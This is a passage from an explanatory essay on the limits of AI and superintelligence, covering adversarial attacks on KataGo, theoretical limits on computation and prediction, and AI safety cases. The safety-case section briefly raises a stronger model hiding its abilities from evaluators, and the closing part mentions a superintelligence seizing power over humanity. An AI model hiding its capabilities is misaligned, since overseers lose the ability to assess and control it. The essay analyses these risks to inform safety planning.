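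- The researchers replaced the type of neural network in case the weakness came from its design. The new program fell for the ring as well.

Along the way they found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. But the repairs did some good. *Beyond the Board* reports that a new attacker beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 65 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and in 27 per cent when it examined 65,536. A later attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the stronger May 2024 version at the higher setting. These results are more than two years old, and Go programs may have become harder to beat since.

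Amateurs quickly learn to protect a ring of stones, so the failure wasn't caused by a task ceiling. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, a training method in which a program plays only against copies of itself and so rarely meets a strategy that a good player wouldn't try. Getting much better at Go didn't help, because these positions hardly ever arise between good players.

The test was also unusually harsh. KataGo could defend against any attack it had trained on, but after each repair the researchers trained a new attacker to look for remaining weaknesses. Most benchmarks don't change in response to the model. If they did, far more failures might last. Human opponents of a superintelligence would also look for its weaknesses, although it could presumably look for them itself.

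### Reliability and judgement

A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its METR time horizon, which is too often for most jobs. METR also estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is much shorter. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, had a shorter 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but a slightly longer 80 per cent horizon of 32 minutes. A model can therefore get better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones.

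The horizon is shorter still at higher required success rates. The two estimates for Opus 4.5 determine its whole item response curve, which puts its 90 per cent horizon at about 7 minutes and its 99 per cent horizon at about 7 seconds. The last figure isn't credible as a measurement, because a few faulty tasks would distort it, but it does show that a long 50 per cent horizon doesn't guarantee reliability on much shorter tasks.

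The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons has persisted, but the tasks that fall within it have changed. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80 per cent horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, the 80 per cent horizon would take a little over 14 months to reach the length at which Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time. So it has been right for years to predict that models will be unreliable on their longest tasks, but a prediction about tasks of a fixed length, such as four hours, goes out of date.

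Research is a harder case because no program can check the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out similarly. Two rejections are weak evidence, since the success rate could still be as high as 78 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and people may judge a rival version of their own work harshly. But METR's staff reached a similar verdict on evaluations that models designed for them, so the weakness at research is probably real.

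### Why the record favours reversals

Models have quickly mastered so many benchmarks that their present failures look more temporary than they may be, because test-makers choose tasks that are hard but not hopeless. A test is useless if every model passes it or if no model will pass it for decades. ARC Prize says that its tests must advance as AI does. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks that models can't yet do, and each new generation of models masters the next ten in order of difficulty. If test-makers choose from the 20 easiest, models will master all of them within two generations. Anyone who looked only at the tests would think that no failure lasts longer than two generations, although models still couldn't do 980 of the 1,000 tasks.

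The inverse scaling contest rewarded tasks with a strong downward trend, so luck probably made some of those trends look stronger than they were. Checking them on private models reduced this effect but couldn't remove it.

Most benchmarks also consist of tasks that people have already done, since a test needs an answer key. The record therefore includes almost no impossible tasks and can't show how often a failure comes from a task ceiling. Open problems in mathematics are a partial exception, because nobody knows beforehand that a proof exists. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1970s, though the same model scored 7.8 per cent on games that untrained people can win.

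The steps between models were small compared with the step to a superintelligence, so the failures that lasted are weaker evidence about a superintelligence than those that disappeared. A failure that disappeared after a small improvement would normally have disappeared after a large one too, but one that survived several small improvements could easily disappear after a large one. The main exception is a failure that greater ability makes worse, as happened with Prompt Injection. To fix such a failure, a developer may have to change what the model learns and not just how much it learns.

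The failures that went away fastest were mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer, because developers can produce thousands of practice problems and reward every correct solution. Where only an expert can judge the result, as with research, they get far less feedback to train on. A mistake is also hard to train away when the situation that causes it almost never comes up in training, as with the ring in Go. These are good reasons to expect the next few models to be better at mathematics than at choosing which research is worth doing, but they depend on how people currently train AI, and a different way of training could remove them.

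## Limits that hold for every agent

A different training method might teach Go programs to protect a ring of stones, but no training method could produce a program that beats a perfect player at tic-tac-toe. The tic-tac-toe limit follows from the rules of the game, so it holds even for agents that nobody has built.

In games, computation, energy use and prediction, people have derived limits that hold for every agent. These limits are the best available evidence about what a superintelligence can't do. But each one holds only for a precisely defined task, and people often apply it to a vaguer task they care about more.

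### Perfect play

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved it. If neither side makes a mistake, the game is a draw, and their program Chinook can now avoid losing to any opponent, including a superintelligence. The best human player, long-time world champion Marion Tinsley, was already close to this limit and lost only seven games in a 45-year career.

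Mathematicians can sometimes prove what the best possible player could achieve without working through the positions. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The game can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow the second player's strategy from there, since an extra stone is never a disadvantage. Both players would have a winning strategy, which is impossible, so the first player must have it. The proof doesn't show what the strategy is, and nobody knows it for large boards.

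A superintelligence that moved second at Hex could never beat a perfect first player. But no perfect first player exists on a large board, and the superintelligence would probably beat any human almost every time. The limit applies only against a perfect opponent, which an agent rarely meets. Most strong players believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, but a proof of this would not have helped Kasparov against Deep Blue.

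### Problems that no program can solve

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program, D, that runs the checker on D itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that D will stop, D loops forever, and if it predicts that D will loop forever, D stops, so the checker is wrong either way.

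No program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof doesn't depend on a computer's speed or memory, so a bigger computer doesn't help. It also applies to a superintelligence, provided that the superintelligence is a program.

Turing's proof only rules out any agent having a method that is right about every program. It leaves open how many individual cases an agent can settle. In 2024 an online group made up largely of amateurs finished working out which of the roughly 17 trillion five-state Turing machines of the simplest type ever stop when started on a blank tape. Researchers had been stuck on the last of these machines for decades. Mathematicians have also designed a machine with fewer than 800 states that runs forever if standard set theory is consistent, although set theory can't prove that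 it does. Somewhere between five states and 800, the usual axioms of mathematics stop being enough to settle every machine. Nobody knows where a superintelligence would get stuck, and Turing's proof doesn't help to find out.

### Problems that take too long

Other problems can be solved, but only slowly. The *time hierarchy theorem*, from 1965, shows that programs can always solve more problems when given enough extra time. For instance, some problems can be solved in a number of steps proportional to *n*³, where *n* is the length of the input, but not in a number proportional to *n*². The proof uses a version of Turing's trick to build a program that runs other programs for a limited number of steps and then gives the opposite answer, so no program that keeps to the smaller budget can match it.

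For any given time limit, there are problems that no program can solve within the limit but that some program can solve with more time. No program can solve the halting problem in general, however long it runs.

More computation can still help very little. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second can do nearly 10²³ in a day. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, that is enough for inputs of length 76. A computer a million times faster could handle inputs of length 96 in the same time. If the problem took *n*³ steps, the same speedup would allow inputs a hundred times as long.

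Working out who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to boards of any size, provably takes exponential time. But that result concerns how the work grows as the board grows. It does not limit play on the ordinary board of 64 squares, where programs overtook people in the 1990s without solving the game.

For many practical problems, nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion routes. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has managed to prove it in more than fifty years of trying.

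*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern, disputes the claim, which some people infer from this theory, that a superintelligence would hardly outdo us. They reason that if most important problems are NP-hard, even a far better agent could solve only slightly larger ones. The essay argues that NP-hardness concerns methods that find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst, which people seldom need. It mentions that programmers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities. They have also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest, a difference that wouldn't matter to a delivery company.

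The essay quotes Ramez Naam, who cited protein folding as a problem that is exponentially hard in some important cases. AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of a huge number of proteins. But it only had to work on proteins that occur in nature, and small errors were acceptable, so its success didn't refute the theory that some cases are exponentially hard.

An agent can also change a problem to make it easier. Warehouse robots don't need to see as well as people do if somebody puts barcodes on the floor. Even where the theory does apply, it limits humans too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, points out that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, even if they couldn't solve NP-hard problems quickly.

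Gwern's reply is convincing for most everyday problems, but approximation isn't always good enough. In one NP-hard problem, an agent has a list of conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it, and must satisfy as many as possible. Choosing at random satisfies seven-eighths of them on average. Unless every NP-hard problem has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even when all the conditions can be satisfied together. The worst case also matters when an opponent chooses the problem. Cipher designers look for problems that are hard nearly every time, so good approximate routes for delivery vans are no reason to expect approximation to break ciphers.

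### The energy cost of computing

Physics limits how much computing an agent can do with a given amount of energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. An operation on 16-bit numbers may erase many bits, but even if it erases 1,000, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient but nowhere near closing that gap. Colder computers would have a lower minimum, and a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it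 altogether.

Other physical limits are even looser. Genewein and colleagues list Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, which is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of computer. That's more than 30 orders of magnitude beyond the H100.

A limit like Landauer's does occasionally rule something out. An agent that tried to break a cipher by testing every possible 256-bit key, erasing only one bit per key, would need about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules at room temperature. That is nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. No superintelligence will do this with an ordinary computer, but it could still steal the key, so even here physics rules out only the method.

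### The best possible average

AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, has a proven ceiling of a different kind. Genewein and colleagues put it at the top of a scale called the Legg-Hutter score, which for any agent is

Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*).

The sum covers every computable environment *μ*, which includes both a world and a task in it. *V*(*μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. No agent can score higher than AIXI.

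An agent can beat AIXI in a particular environment even if its average across environments is lower. Imagine two environments that are identical except that the prize is in the left-hand box in one and the right-hand box in the other. AIXI has to try a box to find out which environment it is in. If it starts with the right-hand box, an agent that always opens the left-hand box will beat it whenever the prize is on the left. That agent's average is still lower than AIXI's because it does badly in other environments. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that a more specialised program may do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark.

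The score also depends very little on how well an agent does at any one complicated task. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an agent that went from complete failure to perfection in it would raise its score by less than 10⁻³⁰. Anything like medical research would take far more than 100 bits to describe. An agent could therefore be useless at medicine and still score extremely close to the maximum. Nor does the maximum score limit how good an agent can be at medicine.

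### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaos theory limits how well any agent can do some tasks that are easy to understand. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses a simplified pinball machine in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the disks are at least *L* = 5 centimetres apart.

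Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*. The ball then hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface is tilted by at least *d*/*R* compared with the expected point. Reflection doubles the difference, so the ball leaves at an angle that is off by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time it reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least

*L* × 2*d*/*R* = 5*d*.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by about five. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

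Measuring the ball's position more precisely helps very little. An agent that knows the position to a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about six bounces. If it measures 1,000 times more precisely, it can predict about ten, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and takes just over four bounces to grow 1,000-fold. More intelligence doesn't help at all, because the geometry is easy and the only obstacle is the imprecise measurement.

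Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces of a ball, because nobody can place the ball more precisely than an atom's width. He gives Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as one reason, but this seems wrong. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is enough to predict about 22 bounces. Heat, air and rough surfaces would make the prediction fail well before that. His conclusion still holds, because an error of a factor of ten million in the starting precision changes the limit by only ten bounces.

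### Steering instead of predicting

Some people still get very good at pinball. Heninger explains that they mostly keep the ball away from the disks by catching it with the flippers and sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it. He takes this as confirmation that chaos puts a ceiling on skill, but the ceiling is on predicting bounces. Players who can keep the ball out of the unpredictable area can go on scoring points long after any forecast would have failed.

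An agent may even be able to control the ball inside the chaotic area if it can act during the game. *Complexity no Bar to AI* repeats a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Suppose a machine can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre at every bounce and give it a tiny push. The uncertainty grows to half a millimetre by the next bounce, where the machine measures again and corrects the path. It only has to predict a bounce or two ahead, so it could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely.

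Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because a small push has a large effect. In the 1980s NASA used very little fuel to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet by making small corrections near the Earth and the Moon, where its orbit was extremely sensitive to them.

NASA's corrections worked because it could calculate what each one would do. Someone steering a hurricane with a butterfly would have to know which flap of its wings would turn the storm away from the coast and which would turn it towards a city. Steering reduces how far ahead an agent must predict, but the agent still needs to predict the effects of its actions. It also needs access to the system, fast enough reactions and a strong enough push. Steering doesn't help a forecaster who can't intervene after making a prediction.

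### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Prediction may have a stricter limit for the atmosphere than for the pinball machine. In pinball, each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds about the same number of predictable bounces, so better measurement keeps extending the prediction, if slowly. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, because small eddies change faster than large weather systems. If he is right, each improvement adds less time to the forecast than the one before. If the first added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, with each adding half as much as the one before, the total could never exceed ten days, even with nearly perfect measurements.

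Meteorologists have usually put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report based on an early computer model. A later study they cite found that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days, and later simulations of the tropics have given limits of more than 20 days.

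Vonich and Hakim challenge these limits with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring the forecast as close to that weather as possible. The adjustments reduced the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts that they adjusted over a longer period, some skill remained at 33 days.

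The experiment shows that GraphCast can stay close to the real weather for a month if it is given the right starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim used that month's weather to find those conditions, and they leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a forecast. They also had roughly ten million numbers to adjust, so some of the adjustments may have made up for GraphCast's own faults. To test this, they gave the adjusted conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, Pangu-Weather's forecasts had improved about as much as GraphCast's. This time its error fell by at most 21 per cent, and the gain peaked after four days. So a good part of the 86 per cent improvement probably doesn't come from a more accurate picture of the atmosphere.

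AI weather models may not be able to test Lorenz's argument at all. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, made tiny changes to the starting conditions of several such models. The smallest differences grew slowly, whereas in physics-based models they grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, as Lorenz would have expected. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found much the same in four newer AI models, which spread errors to larger scales correctly but didn't capture the rapid early growth of very small ones. If GraphCast shares this fault, its skill a month ahead is poor evidence that the real atmosphere can be predicted that far ahead.

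Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, for roughly the same reason that nobody can tell from a lukewarm cup of coffee how hot it was an hour ago and where the milk went in. Their model nevertheless predicted the past with some skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The four official versions of Pangu-Weather support this explanation. The version that uses 24-hour steps makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps behaves more like the real atmosphere, because small errors grow faster in it, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

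These results show why AI models forecast so well, though not that the two-week limit is right. The models learn how small motions affect large ones on average, without having to follow each small motion. An older theoretical estimate suggested that forecasting from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's models use about 40 years. The estimate assumed, in effect, that a forecaster has to wait until almost exactly the same weather recurs. It may well have been correct for that method, but it wasn't a limit on forecasting in general.

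### Three frames of a falling apple

In pinball and weather, the information exists but is too fine to measure. In other cases, the agent doesn't have the information at all. Yudkowsky describes such a case in his short story *That Alien Message*, where he claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's, but the AI would be directly considering it.

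In Yudkowsky's story, aliens send humanity pictures of their universe, one every ten years. Humans have become much cleverer by then, and they work out the aliens' physics from the first few pictures. Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what anyone can learn. Each extra bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a bit unrelated to a question can't help answer it. But he thinks people hear "bounded" and imagine a bound of a familiar size. A webcam frame contains millions of bits, and a thousand well-chosen bits would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

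The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replies that almost none of those bits are about gravity. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard. The video therefore shows two apples falling side by side with no visible attraction, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract each other. To explain the fall with Newton's theory, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It could more simply assume that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

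An AI that suspected gravity existed would also have to find out how it changes with distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull changes by about three parts in ten million, too little for any webcam to detect. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. As a final joke, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in the essay's pictures are computer graphics, made with programs that contain no theory of gravity of either kind.

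Bayes' rule shows why intelligence can't make up for this. For any two theories A and B,

*P*(A | frames) / *P*(B | frames) = *P*(A) / *P*(B) × *P*(frames | A) / *P*(frames | B).

If both theories predict the same frames, the last ratio is 1, and the frames don't change the odds between the theories. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion. The AI can't tell the theories apart by watching an apple on a webcam, so it can only rely on which one it found more plausible beforehand.

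In Yudkowsky's story, the AI would only be considering general relativity, but titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. Yudkowsky's weaker claim is probably right, but it is much less impressive. An ideal agent like AIXI considers every computable theory before it has seen any frames, so it hardly needs the apple to consider general relativity. An AI couldn't rely on the theory until it had some reason to prefer it to the alternatives, and it would need different data to get one.

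No real AI would be this short of information, as titotal acknowledges. Today's models have read plenty of physics textbooks. The argument matters for questions whose answers aren't in any textbook or data set, such as whether a new drug damages the liver after ten years. An AI may be able to infer far more from existing data than people have, but if two answers fit all of those data equally well, it has to collect more.

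### Waiting for experiments

As Genewein and colleagues concede, most of these limits leave open the questions people ask about superintelligence. One is whether an AI could simulate a human brain. Human brains run on about 20 watts, so physics allows that much information processing at that power. Chaos might prevent a simulation from predicting what a particular person will think next week, but it wouldn't prevent the simulation from thinking. And nobody has shown that simulating a brain involves the worst case of any NP-hard problem.

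The limit that probably matters most in practice, and one that Genewein and colleagues list, is that the physical world runs in real time. If an experiment can't be simulated accurately enough, someone has to carry it out and wait for the result.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this with simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Intelligence is a number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β* the agent picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

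*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

When nearly all hypotheses are useless, *r* is close to zero and the chance is roughly *β*. A perfect agent, with *β* = 1, is then ten times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1, which is the largest advantage it can have over that agent. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the perfect agent is less than twice as fast. In one pair of simulations where 90 per cent of the hypotheses were useless, the perfect agent needed 9.4 units of time to make every discovery when a test took one unit, as it might in software, and 902 units when a test took 100, as it might in a laboratory.

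The gap between 9.4 and 902 follows almost directly from Luuk's assumption that test time does not depend on an agent's intelligence. In real laboratories, good scientists also think of quicker tests, or tests that settle several questions at once. A superintelligence could also run thousands of tests in parallel if it had the equipment. So the simulation supports the claim that choosing hypotheses well is not enough, but it does not support any particular estimate of how long research would take.

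Ord proves a more general result about AI systems that build better AI systems. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however short, the AI's ability can't become infinite by any fixed date, no matter how much it gains in each round. A minimum is very plausible, since it takes time to train a model or make a chip. But the result still allows very fast growth. If each round took a month and doubled the AI's ability, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

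How much a minimum time matters depends on how long each experiment takes and how many must be done one after another. Bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, so an AI could finish a long series of experiments on them within weeks. Experiments on human ageing can take decades. No known law of physics forbids a treatment that lets people live to 150, and a superintelligence might think of one in an afternoon. Tests in mice and signs of slower ageing in people could make it fairly confident in the treatment within a few years. But if the first patients were 80 years old, it would take another 70 years to see whether any of them reached 150.

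## What observed failures can support in safety decisions

An AI developer with a finished model has to decide within weeks or months whether to release it, long before anyone knows the limits of such models. Until recently, developers mostly justified a release by trying to get the model to do something dangerous and finding that it couldn't. That failure can be a good reason to release one model, but it is much weaker evidence about the next one.

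### The inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The simplest kind for AI is the *inability argument*, that a model couldn't cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares this to arguing that a robber won't steal a diamond because he is a baby who can't walk yet. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying mainly on inability arguments at the time.

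*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through the argument for cyberattacks. The developer first describes how the model could do harm, for instance by helping a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then tests the model on *proxy tasks*, which are safe exercises that need the same skills. If the model can't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in the exercises, the developer concludes that it couldn't in a real attack either.

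That conclusion holds only if the exercises and test conditions are realistic. The best proxy tasks are steps that the harm requires. For example, a model that can't open an account on a website is unlikely to support itself on the internet. Failing an exercise that only resembles an attack is much weaker evidence that a model can't carry out a real one.

Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the least demanding attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. But AI models and people don't always find the same things hard, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on simple games showed. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that no one has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues rely on watching for new attacks after release and revising the safety case.

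Attackers can also try more than once. If a model fails a realistic test 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance was at most 5 per cent, testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

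### From the tested model to the next one

Few developers can run a long test thousands of times, so they look for a *margin of safety*, meaning a gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. *Safety Cases* suggests measuring this gap with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails at much easier versions, its failures at the full task are far more convincing evidence that it can't do it. The margin must be wide enough to cover improvements that people make after release, such as better tools or further training.

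An inability argument for one model doesn't automatically cover a stronger one. The table's left column lists what a developer should show, according to *Safety Cases*, and the right column gives reasons each point might fail for a stronger, untested model.

| For the tested model | For a stronger, untested model |
|---|---|
| The testers have identified ways it could cause the harm | It may have options they didn't think of |
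| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't use any of those ways | It may find a way that avoids those tasks |
| It fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | Nobody has tried |
| Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability | It may be better at hiding what it can do |
| It will remain unable for as long as it is in use | It may learn more from new tools and experience |
| The testers are about as good as users and the model at finding harmful strategies | It may be better at this than the testers |

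A wide margin can support a conclusion about the next model only when combined with a forecast of how fast the margin will shrink. Suppose the easiest dangerous task takes an expert 16 hours, and the current model can reliably do tasks that take one hour. The margin is four doublings. At one doubling every 4.2 months, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, models would close it in about 17 months, or in a year if the pace rose to one doubling every three months. Models would occasionally succeed at 16-hour tasks sooner than that, and occasional success may be enough for an attacker. The forecast helps a developer decide when to start preparing safeguards, but it can't replace testing the next model.

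Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling dangerous abilities, OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It tests every frontier model it plans to release, and tests again if it makes a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune the model. It starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a danger threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

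OpenAI usually doesn't require additional safeguards for a model it made by compressing a safe one. This exception is sensible because the compressed copy is weaker than the original, so it almost certainly can't do anything the original can't. The exception also covers fine-tuned versions, though the reasoning is weaker for them because fine-tuning can add abilities. It doesn't apply if there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability.

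### What "cannot rule out" meant for Astra

The framework has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

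On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI could no longer argue with enough confidence that Astra lacked these capabilities, though it did not claim that Astra had them. This uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to tighten security and pause any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

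On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra was Critical. This time the evidence came from successes. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack that could run commands on the user's computer. It had also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

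OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, but at first to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The company could no longer argue that the model was incapable of serious harm, so it had to argue that safeguards would prevent that harm. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as potentially strong evidence, but predicted that they wouldn't extend to very capable systems, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

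It isn't clear whether OpenAI fully followed its own rules. Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still planning a revision. It may regard the controls it introduced that month as the required standard, in which case it both set the standard and decided that Astra met it.

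### Two rules for planning ahead

Developers can test only existing models, but safety research and laws can take years. So people also have to plan for models that nobody has built, and decide what limits to assume those models will have.

The Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines from 2017, include the rule that, because there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, interprets this as meaning that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits. That goes further than the principle, because assuming there are no limits is itself a strong assumption. Someone can follow the principle and still think that a limit is likely.

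Yampolskiy supported the stronger version by telling Conn that cryptographers prepare for the worst case, so people who work on AI safety should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, and "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape". But the worst case that cryptographers prepare for is usually an attacker who knows everything about the cipher except the key and has limited computing power. Nearly all ciphers would be useless against an attacker who could try every key at once, so cryptographers who assumed such an attacker would have no reason to prefer a long key to a short one.

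Google DeepMind's rule is more modest. In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, adopted the assumption of "no human ceiling", which means that AI won't stop improving at a task just because it has matched the best human. They give three reasons:

- AI already outperforms the best humans at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting protein structures.
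- AI systems are becoming more general, so it should happen at more and more tasks.
- Shah and colleagues looked for a principled argument that AI would stop at the human level, and didn't find one.

The first reason shows that human performance isn't a ceiling for machines in general, but most tasks give an AI far less feedback to learn from than Go does. The second reason was more about breadth than superhuman skill, because general systems were still well below human experts at many tasks in early 2025. It is stronger now because these systems have improved quickly, particularly at tasks where a program can check the answers.

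The third reason depends on how likely Shah and colleagues were to find such an argument if one existed, and they call this evidence somewhat anecdotal. One possible argument is that language models learn from human writing, so they may stop improving at about the level of the best human writers. But developers now also train them by trial and error, which could improve them beyond that level.

These reasons are more than enough for a planning assumption, because superhuman AI is worth preparing for even if it is far from certain. They also support a fairly cautious prediction, that AI will overtake the best humans at more tasks than it has so far. They don't show when this will happen, how far ahead AI will get, or that it will overtake people at every task. It can't at tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly. Shah and colleagues sometimes word the assumption as a prediction,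 but they use it mainly for planning. They conclude from it, for example, that people will need AI's help to supervise systems whose work they can't check alone.

They also prepare only for abilities that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and leave superintelligence for later. That is reasonable only if abilities don't jump too far between one scale and the next, which is another of their assumptions.

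### The god scenario

In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Wulfsohn (2018) writes that he thought mostly about the "god scenario", in which a superintelligence arrives suddenly and has complete power over humanity. He would have put its probability at much less than 50 per cent, but he hardly thought about other possibilities, such as slow progress or people staying in control. Wulfsohn says he has no evidence that this focus has led others to make bad decisions, and he still thinks people should prepare for the god scenario.

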